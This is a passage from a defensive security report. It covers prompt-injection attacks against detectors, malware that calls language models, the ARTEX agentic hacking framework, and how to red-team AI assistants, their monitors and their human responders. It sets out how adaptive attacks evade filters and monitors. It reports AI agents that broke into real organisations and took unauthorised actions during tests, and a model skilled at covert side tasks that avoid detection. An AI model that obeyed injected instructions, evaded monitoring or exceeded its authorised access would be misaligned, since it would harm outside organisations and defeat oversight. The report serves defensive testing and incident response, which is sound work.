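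The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of the four filters (Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor) and 71 per cent of the time against PIGuard. Many successful texts read like routine office notices, so a detector that flagged them would also flag much harmless text. The researchers also bypassed Data Sentinel in every case. Against MELON, attacks designed without regard to how it worked succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and those designed with its workings in mind succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

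The filter tests gave the attacker the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which someone emailing a firm wouldn't normally see. This made the tests severe, so the figures don't predict how often real attacks would succeed. But many detectors are free to download, so an attacker can practise on their own copy. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which uses a much smaller search, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on one model but let 28 per cent of adapted attacks succeed.

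Chen and colleagues measured the effect of a filter by running the same 1,024 tasks with and without BrowseSafe-Guard in front of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

| Measure | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original attacks that succeed | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Attacks that succeed within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Attacks that succeed within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Legitimate tasks completed when there is no attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |

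The filter blocked 94.5 per cent of the pages with original injections. It made much less difference against an attacker with 64 attempts, and it lowered the agent's score on legitimate tasks by more than six points.

Newer models resist attacks better, but stronger attacking models offset part of that improvement. In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an attack by 16 cooperating agents on 100 simulated tasks, with up to 320 attempts each. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, resisted every attack from three weaker Gemini models within 150 attempts. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, the copy resisted in 87 per cent of tasks after 150 attempts and 66 per cent after 320. Three leading open-weight models resisted in only 1 per cent of tasks.

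The attacker's goals in these tests were harmless tool calls, and the models ran without outside filters, so the results don't show how often Google's products would fail. In a smaller comparison with Google's outside defences switched on, a different attacking model succeeded on 6 of 80 tasks against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts. Because the attacker and tasks differed, comparing the two results can't show how much the outside defences helped.

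### Whether input filters are worth their cost

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes input classifiers as first-generation defences that adaptive attacks have largely discredited. Newer defences instead control what the agent can do. According to the paper, however, researchers have mostly tested these on fixed attacks too, so confidence in them is premature.

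The usual response is defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that an attack can still fail if one of them does. Dehghantanha's *SoK* calls this mandatory because no single safeguard is reliable against the worst inputs, and Kurakin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, but their own attacks also got past combinations of filters. The layers have to work in different ways, as an input classifier and a limit on recipients do.

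There is a good case for keeping the check separate from the agent. Chen and colleagues asked fifteen models to classify pages and, in separate runs, to carry out tasks on them. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page when classifying it. A separate check can also be cheap, since BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models.

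Lost work is the larger drawback. If the results in the last table held for a million tasks a day, ten of which faced an attacker with 64 attempts, the filter would prevent about one successful attack a day and cause about 66,000 legitimate tasks to fail. A stricter threshold for flagging inputs would reduce the losses, but blocking every flagged input is hard to justify when attacks are this rare, unless a single success would be catastrophic.

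False flags do less harm if a flag leads to closer control instead of a block. Suppose each of the example firm's 10,000 tasks a day were a summary of 14 messages, and the detector wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of messages. About 7 per cent of summaries would then include a flagged message. If the firm deleted the flagged messages, about 700 a day would be missing from the summaries. The firm could instead let the assistant read a flagged message but require the employee's approval for anything it tries to send or open outside the mailbox during that session. An ordinary summary doesn't involve sending anything or opening anything outside the mailbox, so a false flag usually wouldn't interrupt the employee.

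## Finding malware that calls a language model

The filters described so far check what enters and leaves the firm's own AI applications. Malware that calls a language model uses one the attacker chose, so its prompts never pass through those filters, and the firm has to find the malware instead. In some ways this is easier than finding a hostile email, because there is a file to examine and the malware usually has to reach a model before it can do much harm.

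### How the program gets its code

Malware that calls a language model contains a few prompts in plain English, the address of a model service and, usually, an API key, a long string that identifies the account making a request. The malware sends a prompt to the service and runs the commands or source code it receives. A scanner that read the file before it ran would find the request for malicious code but not the code itself.

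LameHug, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, is malware that queries a language model. It asks the model for Windows commands that describe the computer and copy documents from the user's folders, then runs whatever the model returns without checking it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, was using LameHug against Ukraine in June 2025. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a model in a live operation.

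PromptLock is a ransomware prototype built by academic researchers at New York University. The security firm ESET announced it in August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware, before its origin was known. PromptLock uses a language model to generate scripts in Lua, a small programming language. The scripts search a computer, copy files out and encrypt them. SonicWall, a network security company, notes that they run directly in memory.

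| Malware | Model | What the model supplies | Known use on victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug (PROMPTSTEAL) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, through Hugging Face | Windows commands | APT28 used it against Ukraine |
| PromptLock | gpt-oss:20b, through Ollama, which runs models on the user's own hardware | Lua scripts | None; a university prototype |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini, through Google's API | New versions of the malware's own source code | None; in development or testing in 2025 |
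| MalTerminal | GPT-4, through OpenAI's API | Ransomware, or a connection that gives the attacker a command line | None; possibly a prototype or a red-team tool |

Google also lists a fifth program, QUIETVAULT, as used in operations. It steals programmers' access tokens, then prompts any AI command-line tools it finds on the victim's machine to look for more secrets.

Some malware calls a language model but hardly depends on it. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, describes samples that query GPT-3.5 for how long to pause before continuing, and pause for two seconds if they get no answer. The samples also make another request to a model but never use the reply.

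### Searching files for keys and prompts

In 2025, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security firm SentinelOne, tried to find malware that calls a language model by searching for the API keys and prompts inside it. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe both searches in *LABScon25 Replay*.

The search for keys relies on their format. OpenAI's keys, for instance, contain an encoded identifier, and other providers have their own formats. The researchers described these formats in YARA, a language for rules that match patterns in files. They then searched a year of past uploads to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files. More than 7,000 files matched, containing over 6,000 different keys. According to Paganini (2025), in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, most of the matches were harmless software in which a programmer had left a key in the code.

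A match therefore shows only that a file can probably call a model. If the example firm ran the same rules on its own computers, it would mostly find keys that its programmers had exposed by mistake. These mistakes are still worth fixing, because attackers steal exposed keys. The rules also need to cover every major provider. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes a separate hunt that found 647 unique keys, about 62 per cent of them for Gemini. Rules written only for OpenAI's format would have missed the Gemini keys.

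The other search extracts text that looks like a prompt and uses a small language model to rate whether its purpose is malicious. The researchers found MalTerminal this way, along with a people-search agent, an assistant for penetration testers (people who attack systems with the owner's permission) and a tool that inserts vulnerabilities into code. Some of these have lawful uses, so an analyst has to review what the model flags.

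A malicious program can also contain prompts that look harmless. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes HONESTCUE, malware that prompts Gemini to write a short program that downloads and runs a file, as many installers do. Google thinks it unlikely that anyone who saw only the prompt would judge it malicious. A model could rate such a prompt more usefully if it also received the code that handles the response.

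Neither search has a known miss rate. Both look for text stored in the file, so they would not find a program that receives its keys and prompts after it starts.

### What revoking a key can stop

An analyst who finds an API key in a sample can report it to the provider, which can cancel it and check what else the account requested. If the provider cancels the key, every copy of the malware that depends on it can no longer get commands from the model, including copies on computers whose owners haven't noticed them. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX and used what it had learned to make Gemini better at refusing such requests.

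Malware can also break when a provider retires a service. MalTerminal calls an OpenAI address that has since been retired, so it probably no longer works as written. The address also let The Hacker News (2025) date the malware to before November 2023. PROMPTFLUX avoids part of this problem by requesting the latest version of a Gemini model instead of a fixed one.

Revocation has several limits, however:

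- The attacker may be able to supply another key. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of May describes PROMPTSPY, an Android program whose operators can send it new Gemini keys through their command channel.
- The program may need no key. Intezer points to Pollinations.ai, which accepts basic requests without any login. A firm can block or watch the addresses of such services.
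- The model may run on hardware the attacker controls, as PromptLock's design allows. No outside provider then receives the prompts or can refuse them.
- The program may borrow the victim's own AI tools, as QUIETVAULT does. In that case the prompts may appear in the tool's history or in the records of the employee's AI account.
- The model may not matter much. The samples that Unit 42 describes would keep running after losing access.

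Google thinks LameHug probably uses stolen tokens to access Hugging Face. Intezer says nobody has established this, and points out that the free tier doesn't require a credit card. If the operators can register new accounts at no cost, revoking a token will delay them only briefly.

Running a model locally has drawbacks for the attacker. A model with 20 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 10 gigabytes, far too large for an email attachment, so the attacker has to download it to the victim's machine, find it already there or run it somewhere else. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that UNC6508, a group linked to China, hosted a local model in cloud environments it had broken into during a campaign against US medical facilities. No AI company could have revoked the group's access to that model, but the owner of a cloud account can notice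 new machines and a higher bill.

### Signs on the network and the laptop

Contact with a model provider is weak evidence of malware by itself, because so many ordinary programs now make it. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* explains that LameHug posed as an image generator and could send the user's requests to Hugging Face while a separate thread made the malicious query, so victims had a reason to expect the contact. Encryption also hides the prompt, so network records normally show the service and the time but not the request. Investigators need the endpoint's records to identify the program and see what it did next.

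| Sign | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|
| A program that isn't on the firm's list contacts a model provider | An application has gained an AI feature |
| The same program starts a command shell or script soon after the reply | A programmer is using a coding agent |
| The program copies many documents into one new folder, then sends data out | A backup is running |
| A script rewrites itself or puts a new copy in the Startup folder | Software is updating itself |
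| A computer with no AI work to do loads a file of several gigabytes into memory | An employee is trying out a local model |

The most specific sign is a request to a model provider, followed by a reply and then a new script. Coding agents produce the same sequence all day. If a firm had 100 programmers, each with an agent that ran 50 commands a day, a simple rule would raise 5,000 alerts a day, and all of them could be harmless. The firm could exempt its approved coding agents on programmers' laptops and keep the rule everywhere else, since a finance clerk's laptop, for example, should almost never trigger it.

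That exemption would hide QUIETVAULT, which works through approved tools. For those tools, the firm can check what started the agent. A programmer normally opens it from a terminal or an editor, so a launch by a newly installed package should trigger an alert. The rule will also miss some code that runs in memory, such as PromptLock's scripts and HONESTCUE's second stage, because the program may not start a new process. Endpoint tools can still record the files it reads or encrypts.

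A provider's service can also carry an attacker's messages without any model writing code. In November 2025, Microsoft described SesameOp, a backdoor that used OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, to collect encrypted commands the attackers had left there and post back the results. Searching for prompts would not help against SesameOp, but cancelling the account cut off the channel. More recently, SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* reported that hackers backed by China had used an AI service's backend API to take documents from compromised systems. A firm should therefore record how much data each program sends to a provider, as well as whether it connected.

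Akamai found malware whose command traffic only imitates calls to a language model. Its requests have the right format but go to the attacker's server. A firm that recognises AI traffic by its format alone might let these requests through, so it should also check the destination against a list of real providers.

### Whether signatures still work

Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro say that traditional signatures fail against code generated at runtime. They are right about the generated code, which may change with every run or, as with HONESTCUE, never reach the disk. Google says in its latest report, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, that attackers' frameworks now generate "single-use payloads on-demand".

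But a signature can still catch the program that requests the code, and a rule can match the prompts or the key even in an altered copy. PROMPTFLUX is a good test because one version has a function that rewrites the whole program every hour. Each new version has to include the same key and the instructions for making the next one. A rewrite could disguise them enough to get past a simple rule, but the program would still have to use the key to contact Gemini. The self-updating function was switched off in the samples Google examined, and Google saw no sign that the program could yet compromise a victim's machine.

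Malware that changes its own code is also much older than language models, and is one reason defenders began to rely on behavioural detection. Malware that calls a language model does things on a computer that are ordinary for malware. LameHug lists hardware and collects documents, PromptLock encrypts files, and PROMPTFLUX tries to spread to removable drives and shared folders. Endpoint tools already look for such actions, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

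Model-calling malware therefore defeats signatures in only one part of the attack, and behavioural tools may still detect it. It is less clear how often they do, because none of these reports compares detection rates for model-written and hand-written code that does the same job. Ordinary behaviour can also go unnoticed, as it did at the organisation whose security team never flagged CISA's testers. A firm whose endpoint detection works well has good reason to expect it to catch programs like LameHug, but a firm that relies mainly on file signatures does not.

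### ARTEX and attacks run from outside

In much of the activity that Google and the FBI described in November 2026, the program that calls the model runs on the attacker's side. ARTEX is an open-source penetration-testing framework that a developer released on GitHub in July 2026. The operator gives it a target and a goal. A planning agent divides the work into tasks, worker agents carry them out with ordinary hacking tools, and the planner uses the results to choose the next step. According to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to outside ones, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek.

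When the attacker runs ARTEX on a separate server, that server also makes the calls to the model, so searching the victim's laptops for keys and prompts will find nothing. The evidence on the victim's side is web requests, sign-ins and whatever the agents do after they get in.

The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. It said in a statement that ARTEX "can accelerate intrusions from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours" (quoted in Anews, *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide*, 2026). Privileged access means rights like an administrator's. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* notes that this describes the fastest cases, not the average. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports another ARTEX case, in which the attackers started with an unused cloud key and took over about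 ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected them. Both times are short for a team that reviews alerts once a day.

The best-known case is the October compromise of ConnectWise, which makes software for companies that manage other firms' computers. The attackers took over application identities (accounts that programs use to sign in) connected with its cloud backup product, and used them to try to enter the Microsoft 365 environments of more than 2,250 customers. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* stresses that this figure counts attempted sign-ins, not breaches. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a China-aligned group, and the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers. If all of those are among the 2,250,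 the attackers got into at least 7 per cent.

ARTEX doesn't appear to add new kinds of attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that Microsoft found only existing techniques and tools in it, though an attacker can vary details such as the source address to get past simple signatures. Google says that the speed and scale of intrusions have changed but their mechanics haven't, and that attackers who use these frameworks are giving up stealth for speed and leaving recognisable traces. Conventional rules that look for unusual volume are well suited to detecting these attackers, though they often miss an AI assistant that quietly exceeds its task.

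The FBI advises organisations to watch for bursts of automated requests, unexpected changes to credentials or privileges, and large data transfers. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) lists the records that a firm using Microsoft's cloud should preserve: Entra sign-in and audit logs, Purview audit logs, data from the central log search, and records of calls to Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to access Microsoft 365 data. The Graph records exist only if the firm turned on that logging beforehand.

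### How much the attackers have automated

Google's assessment changed over the autumn. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in September Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. But one attacker had already used a coding chatbot and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours.

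On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from basic prompting to systems of several agents. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) gives the main example, a framework called exploit_agent that Google found on an exposed server. The framework compares a web application's code before and after a security patch, works out what the patch fixed, writes an attack on that flaw and launches it without waiting for a person. Firms that are slow to install patches are the most exposed.

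The finding covers the discovery and use of vulnerabilities, not every stage of an intrusion. Google forecasts that sophisticated attacks, autonomous at every stage, will appear within three to six months. Its evidence for exploit_agent comes largely from one operator's server.

### Stolen access to models

These frameworks still need access to a model, so defenders have some of the same opportunities that the keys in LameHug's generation of malware gave them. Amazon set up decoys that looked like model services, and between 3 October and 5 November, agents sent them requests containing records of the attackers' own campaigns. An agent has to send a model enough information to choose the next step, so whoever receives the request may learn about the targets and what the agent has already tried. Amazon had moderate confidence that the agents belonged to ARTEX, and it couldn't verify their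 reported successes on systems it didn't monitor.

Cutting off access is harder than it was with a single embedded key. NDTV Profit reports that DeepSeek's models were the most common on the attacker-controlled ARTEX systems in the FBI's alert, partly because they showed no visible safeguards when the operator described the work as a penetration test. An attacker can also switch to another provider or another stolen key. In the most significant campaign Amazon recorded, the agents stole keys for AI models and used them to pay for the search for more keys.

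The keys may belong to a firm that has no other connection to the attack. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, handled several cases in 2026 in which intruders ran up charges on victims' AI accounts, sometimes more than $100,000 in a day. In one case, a botnet made millions of calls in about 24 hours before anyone revoked the credentials. The example firm should give each application its own key with a spending limit, and set an alert for use at unusual hours or from unfamiliar addresses. With separate keys, the firm can revoke a leaked one without shutting down its other applications.

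## Red-teaming the system, its monitors and its responders

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system, with permission, to find out whether defenses such as spending limits, alerts and approval prompts work against an attacker. For an AI assistant, the red team has to test whether the model resists hostile instructions, whether the monitors detect it when the model follows them, and whether people act on the alert in time. Each needs its own score, because making the model more resistant doesn't correct a security team's failure to act on alerts.

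### Planning a test of the example assistant

For the example firm, a first test might go like this:

1. Set the harm to test for. Here, the assistant sends a file of supplier accounts to an outside address that the employee hasn't approved.
2. Choose the entry points. The stages of a promptware attack suggest an email, a calendar invitation, a shared document and a stored memory.
3. Fix the number of attempts at each entry point, so that nobody stops early because the results look good.
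4. Decide what counts as success and which record will prove it.
5. Run the attempts on a copy of the assistant, with invented files and a recipient address that the firm controls.
6. Record for each attempt whether the assistant obeyed, whether an alert fired and how long someone took to act.
7. Repair the fault, starting with the permission that made it harmful.
8. Keep the attack as a regression test, which the firm repeats after every change to check that the old fault hasn't returned.

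A firm should report a separate success rate for each harm, because an average can hide differences in how often attacks succeed and how much damage they would do. In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported tests by NIST's AI testing centre on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five harmful tasks, the attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average. The tasks ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Getting the agent to run a malicious script worked often and could enable further attacks. Stealing files worked less often but would do far more damage than sending an innocuous email.

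Red teams can also define a successful attack in different ways. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition in which most attacks had to pass two checks. Software checked that the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer concealed it. In one scenario, an agent looking for urgent mail marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. Concealment matters when the user sees only the summary, but requiring it gives a lower success rate than counting every harmful action. The example firm should record harmful actions and concealment separately, and check the mail server to confirm that an email was sent.

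### Why one attempt is not enough

If an attack works with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, an attacker with k tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 2 per cent per try, that comes to 18 per cent after 10 tries and 87 per cent after 100. A stranger can make 500 attempts against the same assistant by sending one email to each of a firm's 500 employees.

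An attack that fails in every test may still work some of the time. If an attack worked 5 per cent of the time, 60 tries would all fail about 5 per cent of the time. Zero successes in 60 tests is therefore consistent with a true success rate of up to about 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Dividing three by the number of tests gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

| Attempts, none successful | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of a success in 100 tries at that rate |
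|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Few firms can write 3,000 attacks by hand. They can automate some of the work, but they should treat a test that finds no problems as only weak support for giving the assistant more access.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and quickly succeed in others, so extra tries usually add less than the formula predicts. When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when it operated a computer through its screen. The most detailed recent figures are in Anthropic's July 2026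 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is a developer's report on tests of its own model). The card includes a newer Gray Swan benchmark, IPI (indirect prompt injection).

| Test | Model | One attempt | More attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, five tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99% |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
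| Computer use, no safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99% |
| IPI benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| IPI benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The formula is a useful warning, but it can't replace testing at the number of attempts that matters. The rows don't form a trend, since the attacks and tasks differ. The comparison is fairer within the IPI benchmark, where Opus 5 did clearly better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which failed 5.5 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on the same benchmark.

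### Reading the published figures

Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition that was the predecessor of the IPI benchmark. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and submit the attack for judging only if it seemed to have worked. The 8,648 successes are 3 per cent of all attempts but 13 per cent of the 67,634 submissions. Success rates from two red-team reports are comparable only if both reports count attempts the same way.

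The attackers also had unusual advantages, such as seeing the whole conversation and knowing the exact tool call they needed to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks happen. But the attackers had only one turn, so they couldn't build up an attack over a longer conversation. Successes also kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so there was no sign that the participants were running out of ideas.

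The IPI benchmark replays 1,130 attacks from a later round, chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic ran the published comparison itself. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through public services that may have had some, which should have favoured the rivals. But the organisers of the first competition had given each partner lab the attacks that succeeded on its own models, so newer models may have been trained against similar attacks. Replaying saved attacks also can't show what an attacker would try next against Opus 5.

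Attacks written for a particular model can succeed far more often than existing ones. CAISI's strongest existing attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11 per cent of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, which succeeded 81 per cent of the time. They developed the attacks on some user tasks and measured them on others, which ruled out attacks that worked only on the tasks used to develop them. The attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces.

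CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A firm with little time should therefore begin with attacks known to have beaten strong models. It learns very little if its assistant resists attacks that have worked only on weak models.

Anthropic also used an automated attacker, Shade, which makes 200 attempts on each scenario. In 40 coding scenarios, 0.56 per cent of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded when the model reasoned before acting, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 scenarios. In computer use, 0.54 per cent succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800 attempts. All of these successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5 per cent. That rate is more relevant than the average to a firm whose own use resembles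 that scenario.

Shade had been trained on the coding scenarios against earlier models, so the coding result measures how well its attacks transferred to Opus 5. In the computer-use test, it trained directly on the test cases. Anthropic was still setting up a programme that would pay outsiders to attack Opus 5 itself.

Buyers can't always get figures like these. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published injection results for several attempt counts, OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on its connectors, and Google published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. Google DeepMind researchers have since reported results for up to 320 attempts on newer models. A firm choosing an assistant can ask the vendor for the attack success rate at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, measured on tasks like the firm's own and with the safeguards the assistant will have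 in use.

### Testing the monitors

Suppose the example firm makes 300 attempts. The assistant sends the file in 12 of them, and the monitors raise an alert in 9 of those 12. The attack success rate is 4 per cent and the detection rate is 75 per cent, but with only 12 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 95 per cent. A more resistant model would make this estimate less certain, because there would be fewer successful attacks to test the monitors on.

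Testers can use a script in place of the assistant, so that the test doesn't depend on the model misbehaving. The script can send the decoy file 200 times through the same mail tool and logs, varying the recipient, hour and file size. This gives a much better estimate of how often alerts on actions catch the transfer. Input filters need a separate test with hostile text, along with ordinary mail to measure false alarms.

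The red team should also attack the monitors. According to The Vanguard USA, the US agencies' October 2026 practices are for operators to red-team monitors with both people and AI systems, and to have a policy for shutting down monitors that fail or show signs of tampering. A firm can easily test that policy by cutting the log feed from its test assistant. If the assistant is still running an hour later and nobody has noticed the missing logs, the policy isn't working in practice.

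If several safeguards protect the assistant, the team should record what each one would have done. Anthropic tested a browser agent with a probe that checks incoming text and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. With both on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each, compared with successful attacks in 11 scenarios without safeguards. That result is still consistent with attacks succeeding in about 2 per cent of similar scenarios. Anthropic says an attack must defeat the two layers independently, but its table gives only their combined result, so a reader can't tell how often one catches what the other misses. In a test environment, the team can record each layer's verdict without blocking anything, then count the attacks that get past both.

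A new model is a reason to test the monitors again even if they haven't changed. In its September card, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. The company takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Even a mediocre monitor can help a great deal if someone acts on its alerts. If each failed try has a 10 per cent chance of getting the attacker blocked before the next one, the attack that works on 2 per cent of tries has about a 17 per cent chance of ever succeeding, however many tries were planned. This assumes that the attacker can't switch to another address and that the response is quick. If blocking takes a day, and the attacker can make 100 tries in that time, the chance of success is back at 87 per cent.

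### Testing the people

Teams usually rehearse decisions in a tabletop exercise, where participants talk through an invented incident without touching live systems. CISA has run two such exercises on AI through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and other governments. SecurityWeek reports that more than 50 AI experts from government and industry attended the first. They worked on how to share information during an AI incident and looked for weaknesses in their response plans.

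CISA used lessons from the exercises for its AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook, which sets out how companies and governments should work together, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The second exercise tested a draft with AI companies and with operators of critical infrastructure that were adding AI to their systems. Testing a plan with the people who will have to use it is a good model for a single firm too. CISA doesn't say which parts of the draft changed as a result, or whether the participants later handled incidents better.

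The first exercise covered incidents that threatened an AI system, systems that it enabled or created, or the information on them. That scope would not easily include cases where an agent harms an outsider while its own systems work normally, as when Anthropic's model sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop discussed exercises built around agent failures, and MeriTalk reports that NIST may include tabletop exercises in the work of a new community on AI incidents.

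Some older evidence supports including scenarios with no attacker. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, of which 95 per cent were unintentional. Those incidents mostly predate agents, and successful attacks often stay out of the news, so the figure isn't enough to decide how a firm should divide its exercises today. Brennen's employer, In-Q-Tel, a US investment organisation that serves the intelligence agencies, runs 60-minute role-plays. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting deepfakes just as officials are using it to judge a politically explosive video.

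The example firm could build an hour around the 9.12 message:

- At 9.40 an alert reports that the assistant sent a supplier file outside the firm. Who may switch the assistant off, and who does it if that person is away?
- At 9.50 a colleague's assistant sends another file. Does the team disable one account or all of them?
- At 10.05 the vendor says its logs will take two days. What can the team establish from its own mail server and login records?
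- At 10.20 the vendor adds that one of its internal tests may have caused the messages. Does the response plan cover that?

The last question comes from a readiness checklist by SANS, a security training organisation, which also asks whether a firm has rehearsed handling two or more serious incidents in the same week. On the first question, the Coalition for Secure AI offers a sample division of work in which the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it and the legal team is consulted. An exercise can show whether waiting for the legal team would delay the engineer.

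Brennen wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. A tabletop exercise can show whether staff know the plan, but the firm needs a live drill to find out whether it works. In the drill, someone revokes a test assistant's access while it is working through a mailbox, and the team measures the time until a tool call fails. This could show, as a tabletop would not, that the assistant keeps sending mail for 20 minutes because its old token is still valid. NIST's participants warned that agent failures may happen too fast for human responders, so the firm should also use the drill to decide which steps software must take without a person.

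### Repairs and regression tests

A language model may respond differently to the same input each time, so each regression test needs many repeats. If an attack worked 4 per cent of the time before the repair, and the repair did nothing, the team needs 74 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once. For an attack that worked 2 per cent of the time, the team needs 149 runs.

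Each stored test should include the hostile text, the mailbox it arrived in, the employee's request, the model version and the number of repeats. The team should rerun the test after any change to the model, the developer's instructions, the tools or the filters. They should also test reworded versions of the attack, including some that the people making the repair haven't seen. Otherwise the repair may teach a filter to recognise one email and leave the weakness in place. Limiting the assistant to approved recipients is easier to check than a filter, because ordinary software enforces the limit whatever the email says.

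Regression tests also become less useful over time. Anthropic has stopped reporting an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had been at or near the top score for several releases. The example firm should keep its old attacks, since old faults do come back, but it also needs new ones, because a perfect score on last year's attacks is almost no evidence of how the system will handle this year's.

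### Tests that caused incidents

In 2026, several tests of AI agents harmed people and organisations outside the laboratory. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that three of Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One model also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

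According to TechRadar, Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures and faults in the software around the models. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. This combination is particularly bad because believing that it is all an exercise gives an agent less reason to avoid attacking a real company's server and gives testers less reason to watch where the agent's traffic goes.

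The unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's July tests had a different cause, since the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. There were 19 such actions, spread across ten of the 122 runs. If the runs were independent, the true share of affected runs under the same conditions could plausibly be between 4 and 15 per cent. Counting actions alone would exaggerate how many runs went wrong, because the affected runs averaged nearly two each.

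Google and Meta have also disclosed unauthorised actions by their agents, and Google's include the break-ins at three companies in May. In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 incidents during training and evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. He says about half reached an outside party. They include the break-in at Hugging Face, described in a later section. His own tally is over 80, but he doesn't explain how he counted, and he works for a company that sells incident response.

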